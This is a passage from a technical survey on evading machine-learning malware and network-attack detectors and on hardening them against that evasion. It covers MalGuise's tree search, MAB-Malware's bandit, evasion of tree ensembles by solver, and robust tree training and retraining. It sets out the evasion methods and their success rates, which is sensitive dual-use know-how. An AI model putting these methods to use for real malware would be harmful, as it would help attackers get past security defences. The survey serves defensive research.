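Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, explores sequences of moves and scores an early move partly by what follows it. It could therefore keep a change like C, which helps only once D has followed. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Windows malware in an attack called MalGuise.

Each move in MalGuise patches one function call. The patch relocates the call, surrounds it with instructions that have no net effect, and links the new location to the old one. This alters the program's control-flow graph, a map of which blocks of code can run after which. The attacker can patch the same call repeatedly and vary the filler instructions without limit, so no search could cover every sequence.

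The search starts from the original program and runs 40 iterations to choose the first patch. Each iteration either returns to a promising sequence already tried or adds a new patch, with equal probability. The search then runs the detector on the patched program and credits the response to every patch in the sequence. After 40 iterations, it adopts the patch with the highest reward. If the program now evades the detector, the search stops. Otherwise, it repeats the process from the patched program, up to six patches in total.

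With the detectors MalGraph and Magic set to a 1% false positive rate, MalGuise evaded MalGraph in 97.47% of cases and Magic in 99.29%. Most of the successes needed few patches, and 61% of the evasive samples for Magic had only one modified block of code. The main comparisons are with attacks that use different manipulations, so they don't separate the effect of the tree search from that of the patch.

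MalGuise did much worse against MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, with a success rate of 34.36%. When Ling and colleagues restricted the search to the 25 filler instructions that appeared most often in the successful samples, the success rate rose to 97.76%. The original search could have used those instructions too, but it had too few iterations to find them among so many alternatives.

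### Bandits and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Gym-Malware, an early use of this method against Windows detectors, chose sequences of file edits. *MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested Gym-Malware with 60 attempts per file and found that it evaded detectors about as often with the learning switched off. The paper gives two reasons: there are too many possible sequences to learn from so few attempts, and when a sequence succeeds, the program rewards every edit in it, including the useless ones.

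Their own method treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here, each machine is a manipulation together with its content, such as "add a new section containing these bytes". The method ignores the order of the edits and learns only how often each machine contributes to a success.

For each machine it keeps two counts, α and β, both starting at 1. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. It chooses the next edit by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each machine from the distribution Beta(α, β), whose mean is α/(α + β), and picks the machine with the highest number. The number for an untried machine can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so that machine can still be chosen. The number for a machine with 40 successes and 10 failures will nearly always be near 0.8.

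The four-rule firewall shows how credit is assigned when the search receives only labels. Suppose the bandit picks A first. The firewall still flags the request, so A's β rises to 2. The bandit then adds B, and the request gets through. Before giving any reward, the method removes each edit in turn to check whether it was necessary. The request scores 5 without A and 4 without B, so the firewall flags both versions, and both edits are kept and rewarded. A now has α = 2 and β = 2, and B has α = 2 and β = 1. This step would have removed any unnecessary edit without rewarding it.

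When new content proves useful, the method saves it as an additional machine for use on other files, so it is much faster than a search that has to find good content again each time. In a test on 5,000 malware files, it evaded a LightGBM detector for 74.4% of the files that the detector had originally caught, and MalConv for 97.72%. GAMMA, also using only labels, evaded them for 50.0% and 63.6%.

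Those methods used different manipulations, so Song and colleagues also compared ways of choosing from the same set of manipulations. The bandit did much better than random choice, but their version of Monte Carlo tree search was barely better than random. They had to adapt the tree search from an attack on programs that identify the author of source code, and one designed for malware might have done better.

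The bandit's main weakness is that it scores each edit separately. If edit A is useful only with edit B, the counts still show A as working about half the time. Song and colleagues argue that this rarely matters for Windows malware because one or two edits are usually enough. The counts would be a poor guide for attacks that depend on a longer combination of edits.

### What labels leave out

If the firewall returns only "malicious" or "benign", the greedy search stops after its first round. A and B each leave the label at "malicious", so the search keeps neither.

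The number of extra queries needed without scores grows quickly with the number of manipulations. Suppose there are 20 manipulations, and only one pair evades the detector. If both manipulations in the pair lower the score more than the alternatives do, a greedy search with scores needs 20 queries to find the first and at most 19 to find the second. A search with only labels may have to try all 20 single manipulations and then up to 190 pairs.

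Another way is to make many changes at once and then remove the unnecessary ones. GAMMA does something similar when it has only labels. It gives every detected variant an infinite score, so in effect it tries random additions until one evades the detector, and then it reduces the added content. With 500 queries against the gradient-boosted trees, this left a detection rate of 21% and added 830 KB. With scores and a moderate λ, GAMMA reached nearly the same rate, 22%, by adding only 643 KB.

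MalGuise also loses little with only labels: its success rate falls from 97.47% to 96.84% against MalGraph and from 99.29% to 99.27% against Magic. One or two patches are often enough to evade these detectors, so an unguided search has a good chance of finding an evasive version. Against the SQLiGoT firewalls, however, random changes almost never worked. Labels seem to be enough when evasive samples are common, but a poor substitute for scores when evasion takes many small steps.

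*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes how to construct a score from labels. The search repeatedly alters a PDF and counts the steps until the detector changes its verdict and the steps until a separate test no longer finds the file malicious. A file is promising if the detector's verdict changes early and the malicious behaviour lasts. The drawback is that each score requires making and testing a series of files.

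A defender hardening its own detector can read the scores, so it doesn't have to accept these losses. The defender can also keep samples whose scores fall from 0.99 to 0.60, even though they stay above a threshold of 0.5. A label-only search would count these samples as failures, although they reveal changes the detector is sensitive to.

### Keeping the malware working

GAMMA and the phishing-page search use only changes that should be harmless by design, so they don't test each variant. Demetrio and colleagues report that GAMMA can make 1,400 queries in about four minutes, while an earlier genetic attack made only 100 in that time because it ran its variants in a sandbox.

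Edits designed to keep a file working can still break it. Song and colleagues tested Gym-Malware's edits one at a time and found that more than 60% of the resulting programs failed to run or behaved differently. They rewrote most of the edits with another file-editing library and added checks, such as confirming that there was room for a new entry before inserting it. Their method also runs each finished sample in a sandbox and returns the original file to the queue if the behaviour has changed. Checking only at the end takes less computation than testing every variant, as EvadeML does, but the search may use all its attempts on a file that the first edit broke.

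Ling and colleagues checked a random tenth of MalGuise's successful samples by comparing the sequence of system functions each program called before and after the attack. Because randomness in malware can make two runs of the same file differ, they ran the original files twice, measured the differences, and accepted an altered file if it differed by less than the 99.5th percentile of that variation. More than 91% passed. Many of those that failed carried extra data after the end of the program, which the patching could disturb, or handled function calls in nonstandard ways. The test covers only what the malware did in one sandbox.

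### Query budgets

The number of queries depends on the purpose of the attack as well as the method.

| Search | Response it uses | Budget for each malicious object |
|---|---|---|
| WAF-A-MoLE | Score | No fixed limit in the basic algorithm |
| Phishing-page search | Score | 36 queries |
| EvadeML | Score and sandbox verdict | About 480 variants (48 in each of 10 generations) |
| GAMMA | Score or label | 10 to 510 queries |
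| MalGuise | Score or label | Up to 240 iterations |
| MAB-Malware | Label | 60 attempts |

The EvadeML figure comes from the settings in the poster. These budgets can't be used to compare the methods' efficiency, because the detectors and manipulations differ. An outsider may have to keep the budget small to avoid attracting attention or because the target is slow. Song and colleagues used 1,000 files instead of 5,000 when they attacked commercial antivirus products, because those products took much longer to scan each file.

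A defender has no such limits but has to attack a large part of its training set. Attacking 10,000 malicious files with 240 queries each takes 2.4 million queries. At 0.6 seconds per query, the average that Demetrio and colleagues measured for their gradient-boosted detector, the search would take 400 hours if it ran one query at a time. Most of the work can run in parallel because each file is searched independently. But if the defender repeats the attack after each retraining, it needs another 2.4 million queries each time.

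### Searching for training samples

A defender needs evasive samples that use different tricks, whereas an attacker needs only one version that gets through and can reuse the same trick on every file. Training on 10,000 samples of one trick helps little more than training on a few. If every evasive sample in the training data contains the same piece of a benign program, the detector can learn to recognise that piece and remain just as vulnerable to another.

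Some features that make these searches efficient increase this risk. EvadeML reuses sequences of edits, MAB-Malware reuses content, and MalGuise does better against MalConv with only 25 kinds of filler. A defender may have to give up some efficiency by starting from different random choices or limiting how often the same content can appear. Montaruli and colleagues add some variety to the PyPI search by randomly choosing the encoding for each type of string. Variety within one method may still not be enough, because Tong and colleagues found that PDF detectors hardened only with EvadeML's samples were fragile against other attacks.

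Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, got more varied samples from MalGuise by running it with the detector's threshold set for three different false positive rates. Their detector is a neural network that its operators regularly adapt to new malware. They combined all the successful samples for training. The search ends once a file's score falls below the threshold, so a lower threshold requires a larger drop. The combined set is therefore likely to include both lightly and heavily altered files. But Li and colleagues generated all of them against the undefended detector, so the set may miss attacks that become effective only after retraining.

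Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* by running MAB-Malware again after each retraining. They trained each new version of their random forest detector on the original data plus the evasive samples from all earlier rounds. In tests on three malware families, evasion rates reached 90% for detectors with ordinary training or a single round of retraining. Repeated rounds lowered the rates to between 0% and 1.89% and raised the average number of queries per successful evasion up to a hundredfold. Because they used MAB-Malware both to produce the evasive training samples and to run the final test, an attacker with different manipulations could still evade the detector more often than those figures suggest.

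## Searching inside tree ensembles

A defender who owns a tree ensemble can query it and also read its thresholds and leaf values. The thresholds divide the input space into a finite number of boxes, and all inputs in the same box get the same score. To find an evasive sample, the defender starts from a malicious sample and looks for a nearby box with a benign label.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph worked out how to do this in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, whose conference version appeared in 2016. They look for the input x′ closest to x that the model labels differently:

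minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

Here c is the model's label and d is a distance. They use four distances, and each describes a different attacker:

- **L0** counts the features that change, however large the changes are.
- **L1** adds up the sizes of the changes.
- **L2** is the ordinary straight-line distance.
- **L∞** is the largest change to any single feature.

If an attacker changes one feature by 0.5 and four others by 0.1 each, the L0 distance is 5, L1 is 0.9, L2 is about 0.54 and L∞ is 0.5.

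### Why evasion is hard in the worst case

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding *some* input with the desired label, at any distance, is NP-complete. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

The proof turns each 3-SAT variable into a feature, where a value above 0.5 means true, and each condition into a tree that tests its three variables. Suppose there are 13 conditions and a positive score means malicious. (The paper uses the opposite signs.) In each tree, the single path that violates the condition ends in a leaf worth 13, and every other leaf is worth −1. An input that satisfies all the conditions scores −13, so the model labels it benign, while an input that violates any of them scores at least 13 − 12 =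 1 and gets labeled malicious. A method that always found a benign input quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows a way to do that.

The proof is about the worst case, and trees trained on real data may be much easier to evade. Kantchelian and colleagues report acceptable solving times for all the common models they tried.

### An exact search

Their exact method rewrites the ensemble as a mixed integer linear program, a problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such problems. The paper's example is a single tree with two features, x₀ and x₁. The tree first tests whether x₀ < 2. If so, it tests whether x₀ < 1, and otherwise it tests whether x₁ < 1. The original input is x₀ = 0, x₁ = 3, which lands in leaf 1. With positive scores again meaning malicious, the leaves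 are:

| Leaf | Condition | Score | Features to change | Squared L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₀ < 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 ≤ x₀ < 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | x₀ ≥ 2 and x₁ < 1 | 1 | 2 | just over 8 |
| 4 | x₀ ≥ 2 and x₁ ≥ 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 |

(The paper is inconsistent about the sign of leaf 3, but the best evasion is the same either way.)

The program has one variable for each test: p₀ is 1 if x₀ < 2, p₁ is 1 if x₀ < 1, and p₂ is 1 if x₁ < 1. Each is 0 otherwise. It also has a variable for each leaf, l₁ to l₄, which is 1 for the leaf that the input reaches. The constraints make these variables behave like the tree:

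- p₁ ≤ p₀, because a number below 1 is also below 2.
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1, so the input reaches exactly one leaf.
- l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄), which is the first test.
- l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄, which are the other two tests.
- 2l₁ − l₂ + l₃ − 2l₄ ≤ 0, so the new score is no longer malicious.

For the L0 distance, the solver minimises 1 − p₁ + p₂. Leaves 2 and 4 both achieve the minimum of 1, because reaching either one requires changing only x₀. For the squared L2 distance, the solver minimises 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂, and only leaf 2 is optimal. The attacker reaches it by raising x₀ from 0 to 1.

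Searching a single tree does not require a solver. In an ensemble, however, the best-scoring leaf in one tree may require x₀ < 1 while the best in another requires x₀ ≥ 2, so no input can reach both. The trees share the p variables to prevent the solver from combining such leaves. The last constraint adds up the leaf values of all the trees. The number of variables and constraints grows in proportion to the number of trees, but the solving time can grow much faster.

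A defender can also add constraints that describe the feature extractor. For instance, if exactly one of K yes-or-no features must be 1, and pᵢ is 1 when feature i is 0, then the constraint Σpᵢ = K − 1 rules out every impossible combination of those features.

### A faster search, one feature at a time

The exact solver is too slow to produce millions of training samples, so Kantchelian and colleagues also give an approximate method, a greedy search that changes one feature at a time. An algorithm called symbolic prediction computes the effect of every possible change from the trees, without querying the detector for each one.

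The algorithm walks down each tree, tracking the changes needed to reach each branch, and abandons any branch that would require changing two features. In the example tree, it finds that moving x₀ into the range from 1 to 2 lowers the score by 3, and moving it to 2 or more lowers it by 4. It never reaches leaf 3, which would also require changing x₁.

It then adds up the effects across trees. If a second tree raised the score by 3 whenever x₀ was at least 2, the total effect there would be only −1, and the best choice would be an x₀ between 1 and 2.

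Let |f| be the number of tests in the ensemble and |T| the number of trees. Trying every threshold and scoring each altered input from scratch takes O(|f| |T| log(|f|/|T|)) time. Symbolic prediction takes O(|f| log |f|), because it visits each test at most once per tree and then sorts the results. By the paper's own formulas, the speedup is roughly proportional to the number of trees, although the paper calls it exponential. For 1,000 trees with 15 tests each, the number of steps drops from about 60 million to a few hundred thousand.

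Symbolic prediction finds the best single change exactly, but the search as a whole can still get stuck in a local minimum.

### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues used the fast search to harden gradient-boosted trees that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They had 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images, each with 784 pixels. Their method, adversarial boosting, makes new evasive samples before it adds each tree:

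1. Take the ensemble as it stands.
2. For each training image, change up to 28 pixels so as to push the score as far as possible towards the wrong digit.
3. Add the altered images, correctly labelled, to the originals, which doubles the training set to 23,752.
4. Fit the next tree to the combined set.
5. Make a fresh set of altered images for the next round.

The limit of 28 pixels equals the length of the image's diagonal, and changing that many pixels is not enough to turn a 2 into a recognisable 6. The 1,000 rounds exposed the ensemble to over 11 million evasive samples.

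The hardened trees lost no accuracy on ordinary images. Their test error was 0.20%, against 0.25% for the ordinary boosted trees, a difference of one image. They had to be deeper, though, with up to six tests in a row instead of four.

To measure robustness, Kantchelian and colleagues looked for the smallest change that fooled each model on each of 100 test images. Ordinary boosted trees and random forests were the least robust of seven kinds of model under all four distances. Under L0, which counts the pixels changed, the hardened ensemble was the most robust. The solver did not finish searching for optimal evasions of it even after a day, so the paper reports the best ones found in an hour. An attacker with more time might be able to fool it by changing fewer pixels than reported.

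Under L1, L2 and L∞, however, the hardened ensemble was easier to fool than the ordinary one. To see how this can happen, imagine a detector that takes a majority vote over 101 pixels, each only 0.01 away from its cut-off. An attacker who can change 50 pixels by any amount still loses the vote 51 to 50, but one who can change every pixel by slightly more than 0.01 flips all 101 votes. Training against attacks that are limited only in how many pixels they change does not push the model's cut-offs away from the data.

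The choice of manipulation set Δ determines what the hardening protects against, and a poor choice can make the detector worse. If every feature is a yes-or-no value, such as whether an app requests a permission, the L1 and L2 distances reduce to L0 and this conflict disappears. But many detectors also use counts, sizes and byte statistics. An attacker who pads a file may slightly change dozens of these values, and a model hardened only against large changes to a few features may defend poorly against that.

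### Building robustness into the splits

Adversarial boosting leaves the tree-building algorithm alone and changes its data. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* changes how the algorithm chooses each split. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker can move every feature by up to ε. If S(j, η) measures how well a split on feature j at threshold η separates the classes, they pick the split with the best *worst-case* score:

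choose j and η to maximise [ min over permitted changes of S(j, η) ]

In their illustration, an ordinary algorithm chooses a split that classifies eight of ten points correctly, even though all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker could get all of them misclassified. The robust algorithm chooses a split that gets only seven right, but still gets seven right after any permitted change.

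Only examples within ε of the threshold can switch sides. With 20 such examples, there are over a million ways to assign them to the left or right, and the algorithm would have to check them all for every candidate split. Chen and colleagues check just four cases: none of these examples move, all go left, all go right, or all switch sides. They use the lowest of the four scores.

They tested boosted trees on the same two digits, with the same number of trees as Kantchelian and colleagues, and used the exact solver to find the smallest change that fooled each model. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, the averages were:

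| Distance | Ordinary boosted trees | Robust splits |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.064 | 0.315 |
| L1 | 0.721 | 1.843 |
| L2 | 0.182 | 0.781 |

Accuracy on unaltered images was 99.8% for the ordinary trees and 99.7% for the robust ones. Robustness improved under all three distances where adversarial boosting had made it worse, although Chen and colleagues trained only against L∞. The results were less favourable on cod-rna, a biological dataset, where accuracy fell from 96.5% with ordinary trees to 88.0% with robust ones, and the average L∞ distance rose only from 0.034 to 0.054.

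Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial boosting failed because it never revises earlier trees. The first trees were trained on few evasive samples and stay in the final model as weak points, whereas adversarial training of a neural network updates the whole model at every step. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the same procedure worked so well under L0. The mismatch between the training and testing distances probably matters too.

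### TREANT

In *Treant*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues object that the four cases can miss the most damaging case. They also point out that an attacker sees the finished tree, while the algorithm chooses each split before it knows what the splits below it will be.

Their algorithm, TREANT, models the attacker with rules instead of a distance. Each rule specifies a feature, the values the feature must have for the rule to apply, the range of permitted changes and a cost. The attacker can apply rules until a budget runs out. One of their malware rules lets the attacker add a call to the Windows function SearchPathW at a cost of 20. No rule lets the attacker remove the call, a restriction that a distance such as L1 can't express.

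For each candidate split, TREANT sorts the training examples into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those that the attacker can send either way. It then chooses the predictions of the two new leaves, y_L and y_R, to minimise:

loss of the left group at y_L + loss of the right group at y_R + Σ max(loss at y_L, loss at y_R)

The sum runs over the examples that the attacker controls. The attacker sends each one wherever it does more damage, so there is no need to list all the combinations. For common loss functions, this is an easy numerical problem with two unknowns.

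The paper's example has seven training examples with target values −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. An ordinary split sends the first three left, where the tree predicts −1, and the rest right, where it predicts 2. The total squared error is 2. But the attacker can push the third example to the right, which raises the error to 5. TREANT accounts for this and predicts −1.5 and 1.6 instead, which lowers the error under attack to 3.7.

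If the algorithm splits the right side again and assumes that the third example is still there, it chooses predictions of 1 and 2 for the new leaves. The attacker then does better by leaving that example on the left, which raises the error to 3.75. TREANT prevents this by adding a constraint whenever it assigns an example that the attacker controls. The constraint forbids later splits from making the other side more attractive to the attacker. TREANT then predicts 1.5 and 2, and the error falls to 3.

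Calzavara and colleagues compared random forests of TREANT trees with adversarial boosting and Chen and colleagues' robust trees. They trained and tested each method against the attacker with the largest budget. The figures below are areas under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Robust trees | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
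| Wine quality | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Credit default | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Malware | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

TREANT has a clear advantage on census income but not on malware, where the simpler robust trees do just as well. The malware attacker is also weak, because it can add only three of the dataset's 1,000 features, which record the functions a program calls.

### When adding samples backfires

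Data augmentation did worse in an earlier test by some of the same researchers. In *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019) used census data to predict who earned over $50,000, and assumed that people with lower incomes would lie to qualify for a loan. Under the strongest attack, ordinary boosted trees had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.630. Adversarial boosting, which was meant to defend against that attack, scored slightly lower at 0.626.

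Recall fell from 0.635 to 0.505 because the added samples unbalanced the training data. Only people with lower incomes had a reason to lie, so all the added samples belonged to that class, and the model learned to predict it too often. In a malware detector the added samples are all malicious, so the corresponding mistake would be to flag too many benign files.

Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei avoided the imbalance by changing the loss instead of adding rows. All the thresholds that a tree could use come from values in the training data, so they could reduce the attacker's options for each person to a finite list, with one representative for each box. They then replaced each person's ordinary loss with

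log Σ exp(loss of each representative attack),

a smooth stand-in for the maximum. If three attacks have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, the result is about 2.27, mostly because of the worst one. Each person still counts once, however many attacks are on the list. F1 under attack rose to 0.658, and F1 without an attack rose from 0.693 to 0.710. These are modest gains on one dataset, and the lists can become very long when the attacker controls many features.

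Adding random noise can also reduce robustness. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, found that noise lowered a random forest's accuracy under attack from 0.70 to 0.50 on German credit data but raised it from 0.83 to 0.88 on radar data. They did not test augmentation with deliberately chosen evasive samples. They call it redundant because robust splitting already accounts for such samples, but that is true only of attacks that the splitting criterion can describe.

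### Robust trees in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, developers could train robust trees cheaply. Gerlach and colleagues compared several methods on six datasets, including one on online payment fraud:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.20 |
| GROOT forest | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.51 |
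| Forest with Chen and colleagues' splits | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.20 |
| Boosted trees with Chen and colleagues' splits | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.14 |
| Robust Boost | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 |

GROOT is a later splitting method that finds the best robust split without checking the attacker's combinations one by one. Robust Boost adds trees that minimise a provable bound on the loss under attack. TREANT exceeded its 48-hour limit on all three large datasets, even though Gerlach and colleagues had cut each to 10,000 examples.

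Equal accuracy with and without an attack, such as Robust Boost's 0.78, doesn't by itself show that a model has learned anything useful, because a model that always gave the same answer would have equal accuracy too. Gerlach and colleagues warn that models can gain robustness by mostly predicting the majority class. The detection rate at a fixed false positive rate would have exposed this, but they report accuracy instead.

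Proving that a finished model is robust still takes a lot of computation. Gerlach and colleagues used the exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues and found that the most efficient robust forests took 10 to 100 times longer to check than to train. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) avoids this by restricting the model so that thresholds on the same feature in different trees are too far apart for one small change to cross two of them. The check then takes polynomial time, with a limited loss of accuracy. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted models, such as those built with LightGBM.

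Some undefended trees may need no hardening against small changes. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, attacked detectors of hostile network traffic with a search that reads the trees' thresholds and tries values just above and below each one. The attacker could alter only the 42 of 82 features that a sender controls, and could roughly double a typical feature's value. Ordinary random forests and XGBoost still caught 99.7% of the altered attacks at a target false positive rate of 1%. The exact solver confirmed that the search had not missed better evasions.

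Rajhans and Khawarev got nearly the opposite result on another network traffic dataset, where XGBoost's average accuracy under Square Attack was only 0.299. They let the attack change all 43 features, including those a sender can't control. The datasets and measures also differ, but much of the contrast probably comes from Δ. Zaro also found that XGBoost caught an average of only 40.2% of attacks from families left out of its training data, so resistance to altered versions of known attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones.

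### The attack has to fit in feature space

All these methods need a description of what the attacker can do to the *features*. Chen and colleagues' method needs an ε, TREANT needs rules and costs, and the exact solver needs a distance and any constraints between features. A black-box search needs only a program that edits real objects and a detector that scores them.

In the four-rule web firewall, manipulation B stops a request from matching rule 2 but makes it match rule 4. A TREANT rule changes one feature at a time, so it can't express B. Splitting B into two TREANT rules would make training account for an attacker who switches off rule 2 without triggering rule 4, which might reduce accuracy to stop an attack that these manipulations can't produce. The exact solver can encode B with one extra constraint requiring exactly one of rules 2 and 4 to match.

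The defender has to know that constraint first, and could take it from a table of each manipulation's effects, like the one Scano and colleagues built for Drebin. Without such a table, the only practical way to learn what an edit does may be to make it and run the feature extractor, so the defender still needs a black-box search even with full access to the trees. Developers who guess the effects instead are doing feature-space hardening, and have to test the result against attacks on real objects.

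## The retraining loop

Once a search has found an evasive sample, the developer passes it through the feature extractor and adds the resulting numbers to the training data, labelled "malicious". The original object stays in the data too, because attackers will still send unaltered malware. Only training files should go through this process. If a developer altered a test file and trained on the result, the detector would later seem to withstand an attack it had already seen. Jurečková and colleagues therefore kept their test files out of both the training data and the search for evasive training samples.

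Developers also have to decide whether to add failed attempts to the training data. Jurečková and colleagues added only samples that evaded the detector. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, who hardened a neural network that classifies reports of program behaviour, also added reports that had reached the limit on changes without evading the network.

### One pass, several rounds or every batch

In one-pass augmentation, the developer attacks the detector once, adds the evasive samples to the training set and refits the model. This needs only one search, but the samples reveal the old detector's weak points, and the refitted detector may have others.

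Iterative retraining repeats the attack on each refitted detector until the search finds no new evasive samples or reaches a set number of rounds. Every round needs a full search, so the total computation grows with the number of rounds.

Continuous adversarial training, the method Mądry and colleagues used for image classifiers, attacks each small batch of data just before the model trains on it. Gradients make these attacks fast enough to be practical, but black-box search is usually too slow. At the speed Dyrmishi and colleagues measured for editing real Windows programs, attacking a batch of 100 files one at a time would take 75 minutes for a single weight update.

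Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran 15 rounds of retraining. In each round, a reinforcement-learning agent made between 50,000 and 200,000 changes to the reports, and the network then trained for one epoch, or one pass through the data, on a mixture of original and altered reports. Running a real program for 150 seconds after every change would have taken 31,250 to 125,000 hours by their formula, or roughly 4 to 14 years. They edited the reports directly instead, and a full training session took 45 hours on average.

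### Why trees start again

A neural network can learn from a new batch by shifting its weights slightly, but a decision tree can't change its splits this way. Each split uses one feature and one cut-off, and a tree can't move gradually from testing for a system command to testing for an IP address.

Suppose a training set contains 100 malicious and 100 benign Python packages. Visible calls to a function that runs system commands appear in 90 of the malicious packages and 10 of the benign ones, so a split on that feature sorts 180 packages correctly. IP addresses appear in 80 of the malicious packages and 15 of the benign ones, so a split on them sorts 165 correctly. The decision tree therefore tests for the command call first.

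Now the developer adds 60 evasive samples. All of them hide the call, but 50 still contain an IP address. The first split still sorts 180 packages correctly, now out of 260, while a split on IP addresses would sort 215 correctly. The IP address split is now the better first test, and using it sends different packages down each branch. The training algorithm chose all the lower splits for the old groups, so it has to grow the tree again.

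Boosting libraries can update an existing ensemble without refitting it from scratch, either by adding new trees or by keeping the splits and recalculating the leaf values. But the old splits remain, and Chen and colleagues suspected that leftover early trees weakened adversarial boosting. Refitting from scratch also takes little time compared with the search. The ordinary tree ensembles that Gerlach and colleagues timed trained in seconds, and even an hour on a larger dataset would be short compared with a search that can take hundreds of hours without parallel computing.

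### RAD and its bound

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) analysed iterative retraining in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. Their algorithm, RAD, works with any learning method and a wide range of attacks. Given the current model w and a malicious object z, the attack O returns an altered object O(w, z).

```
input: training data D, attack O, round limit K

for each malicious object zᵢ in D:
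    Nᵢ ← empty set
for round = 1 to K:
    w ← fit the model to D and all the samples in the sets Nᵢ
    new ← 0
    for each malicious object zᵢ in D:
        z′ ← O(w, zᵢ)
        if z′ is not in Nᵢ:
            add z′ to Nᵢ, labelled malicious
            new ← new + 1
    if new = 0:
        stop
return w
```

Their main result concerns adversarial risk, the total loss when the attacker responds to the current model. Writing L(z) for the model's loss on object z with its correct label, the risk is:

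R_adv(w) = Σ over benign zᵢ of L(zᵢ) + Σ over malicious zᵢ of L(O(w, zᵢ))

The model is fitted to something slightly different, the total loss on the original data and all the samples collected so far:

R_train(w) = Σ over benign zᵢ of L(zᵢ) + Σ over malicious zᵢ of [ L(zᵢ) + Σ over z′ in Nᵢ of L(z′) ]

When the attack returns nothing new, O(w, zᵢ) is already in Nᵢ for every malicious object, so every term in R_adv also appears in R_train. The other terms in R_train can't be negative, so R_train is at least as large as R_adv, and therefore at least as large as the lowest adversarial risk that any model of this kind could achieve. Each refit makes R_train as small as possible, and in this sense retraining minimises an upper bound on adversarial risk.

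The bound can be loose. If Nᵢ holds nine variants with a loss of 0.1 each, they add 0.9 to R_train but only 0.1 to R_adv, because the attacker can send only one of them. A high R_train may therefore just mean that the developer has collected many samples, although a low R_train still implies a low R_adv.

The result also assumes that the loop stopped because the attack found nothing new. If it stopped at the round limit, the bound may not hold, and the model hasn't trained on the last batch of samples. The learning method must also find the lowest possible training loss. A linear model with a suitable loss can do this, but tree algorithms choose their splits greedily and generally can't. For trees, R_train is still an upper bound when the loop ends, but the algorithm may not have minimised it. Both risks are sums over the training files, so the bound doesn't cover malware that the developer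 hasn't collected. O must also be the attack that the detector will face.

### One round on the four-rule firewall

The four-rule firewall, with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 0 and a threshold of 4, missed only the request with both A and B applied. The developer adds this evasive sample to the training data and refits the weights. Rule 4 had a weight of zero because it didn't help identify unaltered attacks. But it fires on evasive samples, so refitting might raise its weight to 3 if few benign requests trigger it.

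| Manipulations applied | Rules that fire | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 7 | 7 |
| A | 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1, 3, 4 | 5 | 8 |
| A and B | 3, 4 | 2 | 5 |

The firewall now flags all four versions. Raising rule 3's weight to 4 would also have caught the evasive sample, and the better choice depends on how each change affects benign requests. For example, a benign request that triggers rules 2 and 4 used to score 2 and now scores 5, so the firewall flags it by mistake.

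A developer looking only for evasions would search again, find none and stop. RAD may continue, because O can return the most damaging version of a request even if the firewall still flags it. That version now uses manipulation A alone, scores 4 and has a logistic loss of 0.693. It isn't in the training data yet, and the bound doesn't hold, because the original request and the version with both manipulations have losses of 0.049 and 0.313, which total only 0.362.

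RAD therefore adds A and refits. If the weights stayed the same, the next attack would return A again and the loop would end. The training loss for this request would then be 0.049 + 0.313 + 0.693 = 1.055, which is above the worst-case loss of 0.693, as the result requires. The worst-case loss before any retraining was 2.127.

### When the search misses the strongest attack

Suppose the developer's search had tried A and B separately but never together. With the original weights, it would have returned A, which scores 4. Adding A to the training data might raise rule 2's weight from 2 to 2.5, so that A scores 4.5 and B still scores 5. The next search would return A again, and the loop would stop without having found any evasions. The training loss for this request would be 0.504. But an attacker's request that combined A and B would still score 2 and get through, with a loss of 2.127.

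The bound still holds in this case, but only for an attacker who makes one change at a time. To cover the strongest attacker, the developer has to add whatever the search missed:

R_strongest(w) ≤ R_train(w) + Σ εᵢ

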